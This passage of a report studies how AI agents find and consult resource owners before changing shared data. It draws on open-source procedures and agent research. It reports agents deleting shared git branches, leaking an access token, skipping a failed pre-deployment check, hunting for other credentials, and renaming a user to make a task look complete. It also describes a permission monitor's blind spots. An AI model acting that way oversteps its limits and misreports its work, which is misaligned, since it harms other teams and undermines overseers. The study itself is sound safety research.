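The wording of the question also affects what silence means. The agent told Keller that it would leave the table where it is if she didn't reply, so she has no need to answer if she wants to keep it. If the agent had said it would archive the table on May 22 unless someone objected, anyone who wanted to keep it would have had a reason to object, and silence would be better evidence of assent.

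The value of Keller's silence as evidence would still depend on whether she had read the message. Suppose there is a 9% chance that somebody needs the table. Suppose also that, once she has read the message, she objects nine times out of ten if somebody needs the table and replies half the time if nobody does. If she has certainly read it, her silence lowers the chance that somebody needs the table to 1.9%. If there is only an even chance that she has read it, the figure is 6.8%, not much below the original 9%. Both figures are optimistic, since she may not know about the finance report.

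### Four procedures in which silence counts

Some organisations do let people act when nobody answers, under written rules. The Apache Software Foundation, which hosts many open-source projects, calls its version *lazy consensus*. The steps, as the Apache Software Foundation describes them, are short:

1. Email the project's developer list with the proposal and enough supporting material for someone who knows the project to understand it.
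2. Say that work will start in 72 hours unless someone objects.
3. Discuss any objection, which should come with a legitimate reason.
4. If nobody objects in that time, go ahead.

Apache Airavata's *Lazy Consensus* explains that a 72-hour wait allows for different time zones and people's other commitments. It also distinguishes announcing lazy consensus from assuming it, since only an announcement gives others time to object. Projects choose their own waiting periods, and DataLad's *Decision making process* requires at least 96 hours. The Apache Software Foundation rules out lazy consensus for code changes in projects that require review before a change goes in.

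Debian, a free operating system, has a slower procedure because more is at stake for the owner. Volunteers maintain its thousands of software packages, and sometimes one of them stops. Another developer can then take over the package by "salvaging" it. Debian's *Managing Packages* gives the procedure:

1. Check that the maintainer has neglected the package.
2. Open a public bug report that announces the takeover and gives the reasons, with a copy to every maintainer and any team responsible for the package.
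3. Wait 21 days. A public objection from any of them ends the process.
4. If none of them has answered, upload the new version to a queue that holds it for at least seven more days, and send them the exact changes.
5. During those days, the maintainer can still have the upload cancelled or upload a version of their own.

For the first step, Debian has a conservative test of whether a package is neglected. The package must need work that requires a new upload, and it must show at least one of five signs of neglect, such as six months without visible activity. If the level of activity is in doubt, Debian decides in the maintainer's favor. The whole process takes at least 28 days if the maintainer doesn't reply, but a maintainer who agrees can shorten it. In *debian group on salsa allowing any DD to upload packages hosted there* (2025), a mailing-list discussion, the developer Marc Haber says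 he had just used the process, which was "rather easy" and took him three weeks.

Each project on the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public store of Python software, has a unique name. *PEP 541* (Langa, 2017) sets out when somebody else may take over a name. PyPI's maintainers try to reach the owner at least three times, through the email address in the owner's profile, the one listed for the project's author, and any in the project's documentation. They stop after six weeks. When the owner doesn't reply, the project counts as abandoned only if it has also had no release for twelve months and the owner has shown no activity on its home page.

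Even then, whoever wants to continue the project has to show their own failed attempts to contact the owner, improvements they have made in their own copy, and why a different name wouldn't do. To reuse the name for another project, they also need download figures indicating that nobody uses the old one, which is a check on dependents as well as on the owner. In *RFC*, a comment on the draft, Coghlan (2017) suggested also posting on the project's own issue tracker if private messages fail, so that its users can respond. The process can be slow. In *Is PEP 541 still the correct solution?*, someone claiming a name reports hearing nothing from its owner after five weeks and several messages, while a backlog of similar claims waited for PyPI's volunteers.

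Netflix's Janitor Monkey, a program that cleaned up unused cloud resources, worked much faster. Its rules picked out candidates for deletion, such as a disk volume that no machine had used for 30 days. The program emailed the owner, typically two days before deleting the resource, according to Dice's *Netflix Open-Sources ‘Janitor Monkey’ AWS Cleanup Tool* (2013). The owner could mark the resource as an exception, delete it at once, or do nothing and let the program delete it. Computerworld's *Netflix open sources Janitor Monkey help tidy up unused Amazon cloud resources* quotes Netflix engineers as saying it had deleted over 5,000 resources in a year.

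| | Apache | Debian salvaging | PyPI | Janitor Monkey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public notice | Developer list | Bug report | Request on the support tracker | No, email to the owner |
| Attempts | One | Two | At least three | One |
| Wait | Usually 72 hours | 21 days, then at least 7 | Up to six weeks | Two days |
| How to stop it | Object with a reason | Object in public | Answer, and refuse | Mark an exception |
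| Way back | Undo the change | Cancel in the queue, or upload again | Not specified | Not specified |

All four procedures have a fixed wait and an easy way to object. Debian comes closest to having everything in the table. Netflix has the least, and it permanently deleted things after two days. It could accept that partly because it was deleting its own property under narrow rules, and an unattached volume is less likely to have a hidden user than a table in a shared warehouse. As far as these accounts show, Netflix never notified dependents, so its procedure would have missed the finance team.

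The organisations had also adopted these rules before anyone relied on them, so an Apache developer who ignores the list for a week knows what others may do in the meantime. Keller hasn't agreed to any such rule, and the agent can't create one by writing "silence means yes" in its own message.

### When an agent may act without a reply

For an agent, the decision depends on whether somebody can undo the change and whether the company has a rule about it:

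- **The change is reversible and a company rule covers it.** The agent notifies the owner and any known dependents, waits for the time the rule sets, and goes ahead if nobody objects. If someone objects later, it undoes the change first and discusses it afterwards.
- **The change is reversible, but no rule covers it.** The agent waits for an answer or asks someone with authority over the resource. It can also ask that person for a rule that would cover similar cases.
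- **The change is irreversible.** Silence is never enough. The agent leaves the resource alone or takes the question to a person with authority.

If the agent isn't sure somebody can undo a change, it should treat the change as irreversible. Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein found in *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) that agents often completed changes without review when a reviewer was unreachable, and that some of these changes harmed absent teams.

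According to Apache Software Foundation's *How Apache projects use consensus*, developers in some projects make routine changes without waiting for replies and reverse them if anyone objects. This is less safe for data, which is harder to restore than code. Pinecone, a database company, keeps its customers' deleted data recoverable for 30 days. That is plenty of time to notice most accidental deletions, but too short for data used only in a quarterly report. Keeping an archive for a year would cover the report, although acting on silence would then be a scream test, which means removing something and waiting to see who complains.

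Debian's queue lets a developer finish the work, set it to take effect in seven days and tell the maintainer how long there is to react. A developer who instead asks for permission and waits has to come back to the task a week later and remember the details. If the maintainer uploads a newer version before the seven days are up, the system rejects the waiting one. An agent could schedule the archiving of a table in the same way, with an automatic stop if anyone reads the table or changes its settings first.

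The maintainer can't cancel an upload waiting in Debian's queue, so Debian requires the uploader to stay available to cancel it. This would be a bigger problem with agents, because an agent's session may end long before the seven days are up, and an objection in the thread would then go unread. Either the scheduled job has to check the thread before it runs, or the notice has to include a way for people to cancel the job.

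Owners could also prevent many of these problems by stating in advance whether others may change a resource without asking. Debian's *pkg maintenance handout* (2025) proposes adding a field to each package with a value such as ASK_ME_FIRST, FEEL_FREE_TO_UPDATE or DONT_TOUCH, along with reasons for discouraging changes. A company could add the same field to its table tags. It would need to review the values now and then, because an ASK_ME_FIRST left by a team that has since dissolved would block every clean-up of that team's tables.

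### Reminders

If nobody has answered and the agent can't act on silence, the obvious next step is to send a reminder. *Nudge* (Maddila, Upadrasta and colleagues, 2020) provides the best evidence, from a test at Microsoft of a program that reminds people about overdue pull requests. The program predicts how long each request should take and posts a comment if the request runs over. The researchers randomly assigned overdue requests in 147 repositories to three groups and compared the total time they stayed open.

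| Reminder | Requests | Average time open | Share of replies that were positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,856 | 197.2 hours | – |
| Basic reminder | 4,117 | 112.6 hours | 47% |
| Reminder that names the person holding things up and waits if there has been recent activity | 4,383 | 77.7 hours | 78% |

The full version differed from the basic one in two ways, so the trial can't show how much of the extra gain came from naming the right person. But developers complained about both faults of the basic version. One author objected to a reminder about a request that was waiting for the reviewer, and another objected to a reminder that came the day after they had dealt with the comments. The researchers also didn't check whether people reviewed less carefully after a reminder.

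Before building the full version, the researchers looked at 200 old, unfinished requests and found that 130 were waiting for the author and 70 for a reviewer. An agent should therefore check whether it is causing the delay before it reminds anyone. For example, Keller may have asked a question in the thread or reacted to the post with a question mark, and may be waiting for the agent to reply.

Reminders probably don't need very precise timing. The program's predictions were off by 32.6 hours on average, while predicting the average duration every time would have been off by 36.4 hours. Developers preferred the tailored predictions in small, informal tests, but a fixed interval is a reasonable start for an agent that sends a few questions a week.

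Nudge sends only one reminder per request, to limit interruptions. That is a good limit for an agent too, because a second unanswered message usually means it should try another person or channel. Waiting longer makes sense when there is no hurry and the consequences for the owner are serious. Linux Pro Magazine's *Debian MIA* reports that Debian's quality team decided to send missing maintainers a friendly email, wait 15 days, send the same email again, wait another 15 days, warn them that it was considering declaring the package ownerless, and then wait 30 more days.

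### Working hours and leave

A 72-hour wait that starts at 5 p.m. on Friday ends at 5 p.m. on Monday and gives an office worker one working day. An agent should therefore count waits in working days at the recipient's location, excluding public holidays. Nudge excludes weekends when it calculates how long a request has been open.

The agent should also act when the people who might object are at work. Janitor Monkey ran by default at 11 a.m. on weekdays that weren't holidays, according to OStatic's *Netflix Keeps Open Sourcing its "Simian Army" of Useful Cloud Tools*, which seems to quote Netflix. Dice reports that it ran at weekends, but this is probably a mistake, because the settings in Mirantis' *Configure the scanning schedule* also refer to weekdays, and include a time zone. If an agent breaks a dashboard by archiving a table at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday, it can expect to hear about it the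 same day, whereas a dashboard broken on Friday evening may stay broken until Monday.

Leave is harder to detect than weekends and common public holidays, which were all that Nudge recognised, and one developer complained about getting a reminder on vacation. An agent with access to the company calendar can check whether the owner is away. If they are, it should pause the waiting period until they return, or write to the deputy named in the automatic reply. A deputy can often say who uses a table but may not have the authority to give it up. An owner who isn't on leave may just be busy. Debian advises developers that being busy for a week or two isn't unusual, and for ordinary fixes to someone else's package it suggests waiting ten days.

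Keller's calendar shows that she was on leave from May 11 to 15, which explains why she didn't reply that week. The original deadline leaves her five working days after her return, so the agent keeps it and plans one reminder for the morning of Wednesday, May 20.

### Asking several people in turn or all at once

If a reminder doesn't help, the agent has to ask someone else. Suppose three people could each answer the question, and each replies within a day with probability 0.6, whatever the others do. If the agent asks one at a time and moves on after a day, the chance that at least one of the three replies is:

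`1 − 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.936`

It always asks one person, asks a second only if the first is silent, and a third only if both are. The average number of people it disturbs is:

`1 + 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 1.56`

| Approach | Answer within 1 day | Within 2 days | Within 3 days | People disturbed on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 60% | 84% | 93.6% | 1.56 |
| One, then the other two together | 60% | 93.6% | 93.6% | 1.8 |
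| All three at once | 93.6% | 93.6% | 93.6% | 3 |

Asking all three people at once gives the same chance of an answer within one day as asking them in turn gives within three, but it disturbs 1.44 more people on average. At 0.42 staff-hours per person, that takes up 0.60 more staff-hours. If the agent allows a full day for each person, asking in turn takes 1.56 days on average, so asking all three at once saves 0.56 days. The time saved is worth the extra interruptions only if each day of delay loses the company more than about 1.1 staff-hours. Storing events_daily_v1 for another day costs almost nothing, so the agent should ask in turn. If a job that feeds forty dashboards is waiting for the answer, the agent should ask all three at once.

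The calculation probably overestimates the chance of getting an answer by asking everyone at once, because it ignores the bystander effect. If that effect reduced each person's chance of replying to below about 26%, asking all three would be less likely to get an answer than asking one person alone. The three may also be silent for a shared reason, such as a team trip, in which case the chance of an answer is below 93.6% with either approach. Picking people from different teams helps, provided they all know the resource.

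People who didn't answer in time may still reply. Once the agent has its answer, it should tell everyone else it asked, so that nobody spends time looking into a question that is already settled.

Asking more people can help only when the agent needs facts. If it needs a decision and the owner doesn't reply, it has to contact someone with authority over the resource, usually the owner's manager or the head of the department. The message should say whom the agent has already asked and when, and what decision it needs. It should also say that the question is still unanswered, because a manager may read "no objections so far" as agreement. At PyPI, volunteers can pass an unclear case to the Packaging Workgroup, which has the final say and can depart from the usual conditions. A company also needs someone who can make final decisions and exceptions, or questions about abandoned tables will go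 unresolved.

### When the recipient is the wrong person

A reply of "not mine" is still useful, especially if the person knows who the owner is. The agent should ask who looks after the resource now, either in its first message or right after the reply. It then has to write to the person named, which current agents sometimes fail to do.

In the new message, the agent should say who referred it and what they said, so that the recipient can correct a misunderstanding at once. It should also include its findings so far, because starting again from "do you own this?" wastes what the last person told it.

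An agent should limit how many referrals it follows, because each one takes up somebody's time. With events_daily_v1, it can reasonably disturb only two people, and two referrals is a sensible default elsewhere too. If a referral leads back to someone the agent has already asked, the agent should stop there and take the question to a manager above both teams, because when two teams each name the other, probably neither is responsible for the resource.

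Once the agent has found the owner, it should propose a correction to the record that listed the wrong one. An ownership record is also a shared resource, so the agent shouldn't overwrite it on its own. For an ownership file, it can open a pull request that links to the message where the new owner accepted the resource. For a tag, it can ask the new owner to make or approve the edit. If the agent has learned only that a listed team is not the owner, it can propose a dated note saying this, so that the next agent doesn't send that team the same question.

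### Whether the reply is an approval

A prompt, friendly reply can still be unclear. The agent needs to know whether the person has the authority to make decisions about the resource, what they agreed to, and how long their agreement lasts.

Objecting should take less authority than approving. In Debian's salvaging process, any member of the team responsible for a package can stop the takeover or agree to it, but cannot agree against the maintainer's expressed will. An agent should follow the same pattern. If an analyst who doesn't own a table says she needs it, the agent should stop and tell the owner, but if she says nobody needs it, the agent still needs the owner's consent. If two people with authority disagree, the agent should tell each of them what the other said and wait for them to settle it.

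When an owner gives a vague reply, such as "should be fine" or a thumbs-up, the agent should ask one follow-up question. The easiest is to restate the approval in full and ask for a yes: "So I may rename the field `rate` to `base_rate` in the shipping-rates file this week, and you're approving that for the payments team?" The owner can read this in a few seconds, and any mistake will be obvious. If the answer is still vague, the agent should treat it as no approval.

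In the online shop, suppose the payments lead replies, "Yes, once the warehouse has updated its label software." The agent should record:

- the resource, which is that one file;
- the change, which is renaming that one field, not tidying up the others while it is there;
- the condition, which is a working update at the warehouse;
- who approved it, for which team and on what date;
- when the approval lapses.

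The record belongs in the ticket or pull request.

Few people put an end date on their approval, so the agent should suggest one. The asset may gain new uses that the owner hasn't heard about, which is a bigger risk than a change of owner. At the rate Facebook saw among its data pipelines, the chance that an asset changes hands within a month of the approval is under 3%. A few weeks is usually long enough, and the approval should end before any date on which the facts may change. If someone approves archiving an idle table in May, the approval should lapse before the quarter ends on June 30, when reports may start to read the table.

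The agent should recheck the resource just before acting. Netflix replaced Janitor Monkey with Swabbie, which, like Janitor Monkey, marks unused resources and notifies their owners. According to Netflix, Swabbie also rechecks each resource before deleting it and unmarks any that no longer meet the rules for deletion. Pinecone similarly distinguishes between guessing that something looks deletable and being sure that deleting it is safe.

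For the shipping-rates file, the agent would check that:

1. the file is the same as when the payments lead approved the change;
2. the owner is the same;
3. the access log shows no new readers;
4. nobody has objected in the thread since;
5. the warehouse has confirmed that its labels print correctly with the new field name.

If any check fails, the agent should go back to the payments lead with the new information. It should run the checks within minutes of the change, since a check from the night before would miss a program that someone deployed that morning.

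### The answer about events_daily_v1

Keller replies a few hours after the reminder on May 20: "Not us, sorry. We took the dashboards but never the tables. Try Jonas Weber." Weber is the director growth-data used to report to. The catalogue's entry for growth-data has no parent group, so the agent couldn't have found him there.

The agent adds Weber to the thread, says that Keller suggested him, and repeats what it could and couldn't check. Weber answers the next morning, "Should be fine." Because that isn't clear approval, the agent asks him to confirm that the table now belongs to his department before it archives anything. It also reminds him that any report that reads the table, including those that run only once a quarter, would fail until someone restored it.

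Weber replies, "It's ours, but finance uses it to count active customers after every quarter closes. I get the report. Leave it."

Archiving the table and restoring it would take two hours each quarter, while the storage saved is worth one staff-hour in total, so the agent leaves the table where it is and tells Helen Brandt why. With Weber's agreement, it changes the owner tag to his department and adds a note that finance reads the table in the first weeks of each quarter. Asking two people took nearly as much time as deleting the table would have saved, but the next agent that sorts the warehouse by size won't need to ask either of them.

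## How well current agents find and consult owners

Real agents are less dependable than the invented one in the events_daily_v1 case, which followed up a referral and didn't accept "should be fine" as approval. Developers have published some guidance on how their models should treat other people's property, with examples of what went wrong, and researchers have tested agents on parts of the job.

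### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI's public Model Spec describes the behaviour the company wants from its models. OpenAI added two principles for agents on September 12, 2025, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). The October 27 version of the *Model Spec* (2025) sets them out in detail.

One principle is that an agent should stay within a scope it has agreed with its user. The scope covers which sub-goals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, and when it has to stop and ask. The agent needs the user's approval to go beyond this scope, even when doing so seems to be in the user's interest. OpenAI suggests recording the scope in a form with fields for the permitted tools, limits on their use, the latest time and the maximum cost, plus free text for anything else. The form has no field for an owner whose consent the agent needs, so that would have to go in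 the free text.

The other principle is to keep side effects small, especially irreversible ones. The agent should prefer methods that are easy to undo and that disrupt "the user, as well as non-users" as little as possible. OpenAI suggests that the agent make a backup, do a trial run, or write down how to reverse its actions before it takes an irreversible step. In OpenAI's example, an agent asked to delete old promotional emails offers to archive them instead.

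Owners and dependents are therefore among the people an agent should avoid disrupting. But under both principles the user gives the approval, and in the accompanying examples the user owns everything at stake, such as an inbox or a travel account. A model could therefore follow this guidance closely and still never consult another team before changing that team's table.

An agent might even hesitate to contact owners. OpenAI counts sending an email as a side effect. It also says that a model advising a user about a difficult situation with a peer must never message that peer on its own initiative. That rule makes sense for a private quarrel, but a cautious model could also apply it to a question about storage. A requester can prevent this by including permission to consult owners in the task's scope, such as "You may message the owner of any table you want to archive."

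OpenAI ranks instructions by their source, and anything that reaches the model through a tool has no authority by default. That would include Jonas Weber's "Leave it", which would reach the agent through a chat tool. Since October 2025, OpenAI has allowed that some tool results may have implicit authority, if that fits the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects. But if Helen Brandt told the agent to archive the table anyway, the ranking alone would favour her instruction, even though she doesn't own the table.

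In a separate explanation of the document, OpenAI says it expects an agent to fill in the details of a vague instruction while carefully controlling side effects. "Cut storage costs" is that kind of instruction. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists a revision of October 29, 2026 that changed OpenAI's guidance on side effects, so the 2025 wording may no longer apply. Written guidance is also weak evidence of behaviour, and OpenAI said in the 2025 version that its models did not yet fully follow it.

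### Anthropic's incident log

Anthropic keeps an internal log of its agents' misbehaviour. In one entry, an agent misread an instruction and deleted remote git branches, the copies on a server that colleagues share. In others, an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and an agent tried to run migrations, which change a database's structure, on a production database. Anthropic says it also described this overeager behaviour in the system card (a report on a model's tests) for Claude Opus 4.6, which later deleted the PocketOS database.

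The company gives more detail on a few cases that it adapted from the log:

- A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the remote branches, wrote a pattern that matched some of them and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.
- A user said "cancel my job". The agent searched the cluster, picked the job with the closest name and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to somebody else.
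- An agent whose login failed went through settings files looking for other tokens, much as the PocketOS agent apparently did.
- A check failed before a deployment, and the agent tried again with an option that skips the check.

In the first two cases, the agent didn't consult records that would probably have identified the owner in seconds. Git shows who last worked on a branch, and a cluster normally lists the user who started each job.

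A rule to ask before changing other people's resources can restrain an overeager agent, one that goes beyond what the user would approve. But an agent that has mistaken a shared resource for its own won't apply the rule, so agents have to look up the owner even when a resource appears to be their own.

The log can't show how common this is, because Anthropic doesn't say how many tasks its agents completed without trouble. The 52 overeager actions that Anthropic used to test its permission check come from sessions in which an employee refused an action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so they don't include harm that nobody noticed.

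### Why a permission check can't replace the owner

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model checks whether the user has authorised a riskier action before allowing it. This model sees only the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the model to a bad decision. It also removes tool results, mainly because they may contain hostile instructions.

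Both choices are reasonable, but they mean the check never receives the owner tag, the catalogue entry or the query log. If the agent tried to archive events_daily_v1, the check would probably block it, because Brandt asked for savings and never named the table. That is the right result, though the reason for it is unrelated to finance's report. If Brandt then typed "yes, archive events_daily_v1", the check would probably allow the command, whoever owned the table.

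The check might also block a change that the owner has approved. If Weber, the owner, had approved the archiving in Slack, his message would have reached the agent as a tool result, so the check wouldn't have received it. It might then have blocked the archiving until Brandt repeated the approval herself.

Even when repeated blocks stop the agent, the question goes to the user rather than the owner. If no user is present, the process ends.

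Making the check stricter wouldn't fill this gap. Used alone, the quick first stage of the two-stage check missed 6.6% of overeager actions, fewer than the full check missed, but it blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions, about 20 times as many as the full check. Anthropic also tried rewording the check's instructions to reduce the misses, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. A check on ownership would need information that this one lacks, such as the owner's name from a trusted record and a ticket with that person's approval.

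### Simulated colleagues in TheAgentCompany

An early test did let agents ask colleagues. In *The Agent Company*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2024) built an imaginary software firm with code repositories, shared files, a task tracker and chat. The agents had 175 tasks, such as writing code or collecting figures for the finance department. Xu and colleagues wrote the tasks so that an agent might have to ask a co-worker but wouldn't need to ask the user. A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, played the co-workers, each with a name, a role and a list of responsibilities. On some tasks, agents earned credit for contacting the right person, such as the finance director who could settle an ambiguous point.

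Two failures bear directly on finding owners. In one task, an agent asked a colleague, Alex, whom it should introduce itself to next. Alex recommended Chen Xinyi on the frontend team, but the agent never wrote to her and treated the task as finished. In another task, an agent couldn't find in the company chat the person it was supposed to question, so it changed another user's name to that person's.

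The renaming is worse than a failed search because a list of users is a shared resource, and the next person to look up that name would have found the wrong colleague. The agent damaged a record it was only supposed to read, apparently because doing so made the task look complete.

These are anecdotes, and Xu and colleagues don't report how often either failure happened. They are also old, since the best model in the paper was Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model that completed 30.3% of tasks and that newer models have long since overtaken. Most models had particular trouble with tasks that involved the chat, though those tasks may also have been harder in other ways. Both failures are still worth including in any new test, because an agent that codes better won't necessarily follow up a referral.

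### When a lookup hides the second match

A newer preprint, *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, November 16, 2026), examines what agents do when two people match a search but it returns only one of them.

Zhao and colleagues started with tau-bench, an existing test in which an agent serves simulated customers of an online shop. Its lookup takes a name and a zip code and returns the first customer who matches, without indicating that there may be others. This does no harm in the original test because no two customers share both details. The researchers added a second customer with the same name and zip code to 87 tasks and ran 13 agents, none among the newest, on those tasks.

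When the lookup returned the other customer first, the agents changed that person's orders or used their payment method in 23.2% of conversations. The rate was 25.8% when the simulated customer could also give their own street address if asked. The agents mostly made these changes without first questioning whether they had the right account. Two of the newest models, which ran 40 of the tasks, did the same in about one conversation in five.

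When the lookup returned the right customer first, no agent changed the wrong account, so a fair comparison with other lookups averages the results from the two orders. The table shows these averages, as percentages of conversations, for the customer who knew the street.

| What the lookup returned | Wrong account changed | Other customer's details revealed | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first match only | 12.9 | 46.0 | 38.4 |
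| Every match | 4.2 | 30.1 | 54.9 |
| Every match, with part of the street hidden | 0.9 | 7.6 | 64.5 |
| Nothing until the customer's street matched an account | 0 | 0 | 66.5 |

Showing agents every matching profile cut changes to the wrong account by about two-thirds. But the agents then read both profiles and often repeated the other customer's details in the conversation. Hiding part of the street reduced these disclosures, although in nearly two-thirds of eligible conversations the agent still read out the other customer's street name when asking which address was right.

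The zeros in the last row follow from the design, because the agent never sees the other account. They also assume a customer who knows the street and tells the truth. In that row, the researchers measured whether the extra step interfered with the agents' work. It didn't, and agents completed 66.0% of the tasks when there was only one such customer.

An agent can make the same mistake when it looks up owners. If a company employs two people called Maria Keller and the directory returns only the first, the agent may write to the wrong one. This does less damage, because she can reply that she has never heard of the table. Mistaking one table or job for another could destroy another team's work before anyone replied.

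Asking a question doesn't help if the agent accepts an answer that doesn't resolve its doubt. Zhao and colleagues counted 14 changes that the two newest models made after raising a doubt about the account. None followed an answer that identified the right account, and ten followed an answer that didn't distinguish between the two accounts.

### Why agents act on the record they can see

Zhao and colleagues ran a simpler test to find out what stops an agent, using 16 requests such as "cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva". The cancellation was irreversible, and in most versions two reservations matched the name equally well, so the agent should have asked which one the user meant. The table shows how often agents went ahead, as an average for 36 earlier agents and a range for the three newest models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

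| What the search showed | Earlier agents | Newest models |
|---|---|---|
| The only reservation that exists | 80% | 96–100% |
| The first of two, with no sign of the other | 79% | 93–100% |
| The first of two, with a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| The first of two, where the tool's description says it returns only the first | 84% | 38–81% |
| The first of two, with a count of two | 54% | 0% |
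| Both reservations | 20% | 0% |

Many of the earlier agents went ahead with a cancellation even when the search results showed two reservations. Most could report the number correctly when asked separately. Opening the second reservation seems to matter. Agents that opened it rarely cancelled, while about three-quarters of the others cancelled the one they were already viewing. The agents chose whether to open it, so this doesn't prove that opening it caused the restraint. More reasoning time helped at least one model. When its reasoning setting was high instead of low, gpt-oss-120b went from opening the second reservation in under 10% of runs to over 90%, and it almost stopped cancelling when there were two.

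The newest models opened the second record whenever the search counted one. With no hint, they acted as if there were only one, and for a reason that better models won't remove. If everything an agent can read looks the same in two situations, then before it asks anyone it must behave the same way in both:

`P(acts before asking | one match) = P(acts before asking | two matches)`

The same reasoning applies to events_daily_v1. In the middle of the quarter, the 14-day log, the code search and the lineage all look the same whether or not finance has a quarterly report. An agent that deletes the table 60% of the time when there is no report will therefore also delete it 60% of the time when there is one. It can distinguish the two cases only by getting a longer log or asking somebody.

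Extra instructions have the same limit. Telling agents in the prompt to do only what the user's words authorised cut cancellations from 54% to 9% when the search gave a count, but it also made them more reluctant to cancel when only one reservation existed. When the search gave no hint, the instruction reduced action about equally with one reservation and with two, so it made agents more cautious without making them better at spotting the problem.

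Outside the laboratory, lookup tools often cut off their results without indicating it. Zhao and colleagues had a language model examine the source code of 418 lookup tools. Among those in real toolkits that limit their results, about two in five gave no sign that more existed. Nearly all showed at least ten results, so two people with the same name would both appear, but a search for everything tagged "growth-data" could easily exceed the limit. Even when a tool indicates that there are more results, agents may not request them. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of one system's logs in which no agent ever requested the second part of a long result.

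### Reassuring requesters and undo buttons

The requester's wording can make an agent more or less likely to go ahead with a change. In another set of tasks, Zhao and colleagues had the user ask the agent to remove a record that still had one thing attached, such as a folder with one file or an account assigned to one project. When the user wrongly added that nothing was attached, agents went ahead in 28% of runs, compared with 67% when the user didn't mention it. The agents apparently treated the remark as a claim to check against the record.

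The reverse happened with the flights. When the user added "There is only one flight reservation for Sophia Silva" and the search found two, agents went ahead more often, in 78% of runs instead of 65%. The two sets of tasks differ in several ways, so the explanation is uncertain. Earlier agents may check claims about the record they are about to change but trust claims about any other record.

If that is right, it is risky for a requester to say "nobody else uses this table", because the evidence against it is in somebody else's report. The three newest models never acted on a false claim that a record had nothing attached, but they could see the contradiction in the search result.

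Zhao and colleagues accept acting before a doubt is settled only if the agent tells the user about the doubt while the action can still be undone. This is close to notifying an owner of a reversible change. They tested it on 13 earlier agents by making the action reversible and adding a tool to restore the record. Agents that had held back now acted more often, but of the 12 that acted, 11 told the user about the second match in at most half of the runs in which they acted. A user who isn't told has no reason to restore the record, so a company that lets agents archive tables as long as they notify the owner should have the archiving tool send the notice automatically.

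### Tests of asking and abstaining

Other recent tests, as Zhao and colleagues summarise them, suggest that noticing a problem and stopping for it are separate abilities:

- CAR-bench (2026) includes requests that the agent has to clarify before acting. Frontier models succeed consistently on fewer than half of them, because they act too early.
- InteractComp (2026) gives search agents ambiguous questions, and they rarely ask what the user meant.
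- AgentAbstain (2026) pairs a task that the agent should do with a version that it should refuse, by altering the instruction, a tool or the surroundings.
- A 2025 study found that agents which name a risk often go ahead anyway.
- A 2026 study found that agents act on claims they come across in files and logs without checking current evidence. An old owner tag is a claim of this kind.

Without pairs like AgentAbstain's, an agent that refuses everything would get a perfect score for caution. Some developers have tried gates, which are programs that check an agent's target before the action runs. Zhao and colleagues report that one gate eliminated actions on the wrong target, but agents completed fewer tasks.

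In most of these tests, the agent can ask only the user, not the owner of whatever it is about to change.

### What a test of the whole chain would measure

None of these tests follows an agent from the first lookup through the owner's reply to the change. SlackBench ends when the agent finds its answer in the chat. In the value-of-information experiments, the user answers every question, and agents in the wrong-account study could also ask only the user. Choudhury and colleagues tested what agents do when a reviewer is unreachable, which is one step near the end of the process. TheAgentCompany comes closest, with colleagues who know different things, but it wasn't designed around changes that could harm someone outside the conversation.

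A fuller test could use an imaginary company of that kind and add an access log, a service catalogue, an on-call roster and several hundred tables. The designers would decide who really owns and uses each table, then make some of the records wrong in known ways. The simulated clock would have to run past the end of the quarter, since an agent that deletes finance's table in May does no visible harm until July. The test would measure:

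1. whether the agent reaches someone with authority over the resource, and how many people it disturbs on the way;
2. how many of the dependents that a search could reveal it finds, and whether it reports the places it couldn't search;
3. how often it asks when the answer could change its decision, and how often when it couldn't;
4. whether a reader who knows only what the recipient knows can make the right decision from its message;
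5. what it does with a referral, a vague answer, a conditional yes, a refusal and silence;
6. what has broken by the end of the simulated year, how much storage the company has saved and how much staff time the questions took.

The cases should come in pairs that differ in one hidden fact, such as whether a quarterly report exists. In some pairs, the agent should be able to find the fact by looking harder. In others, only a person should know it, so the agent has to ask.

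The mix of test cases substantially affects the result. With the staff-hours used earlier, asking about a table before deleting it is worth `(1 − p) − 0.42`, where *p* is the share of tables with a dependent, and leaving every table alone is worth nothing. If 9% of the tables have a dependent, asking is worth 0.49 staff-hours per table. If the test's designers give half the tables a dependent to make the test interesting, asking is worth 0.08, and an agent that leaves every table alone looks almost as good as one that consults people well. The designers should report the two kinds of case separately, then weight them by how often each occurs in practice.

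A single overall score also wouldn't show where agents fail. If errors were independent, an agent that got each of the six steps right 90% of the time would get all six right in only 53% of cases. Real errors probably aren't independent, because an agent can correct an earlier mistake in a later step. An agent that writes to the wrong manager may still succeed if she names the right one and the agent follows up.

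The simulated colleagues would need the most work. A language model playing an engineer will probably answer promptly and politely, and may offer information that the engineer wouldn't have. The designers would have to make some colleagues go on leave, misremember, or reply "should be fine" without reading the whole message. They could check the simulation by sending a sample of the agents' messages to real employees and comparing their answers with the simulated ones.

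A test needs many runs to rule out rare harm. If an agent destroys nothing that anyone needs in 300 independent runs, the true rate of such harm could still be as high as about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The results are also unreliable if agents behave better or worse because they suspect a test. OpenAI told its models in 2025 to treat side effects as real even when they are probably in a simulation, but the test's designers would have to check that the models do so.

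Finally, some employees should do the same tasks with the same records. Xu and colleagues lacked the resources for a human comparison. Without one, an agent that finds the right owner in 70% of cases could be missing owners that an employee would find, or doing as well as anyone can with that company's records.
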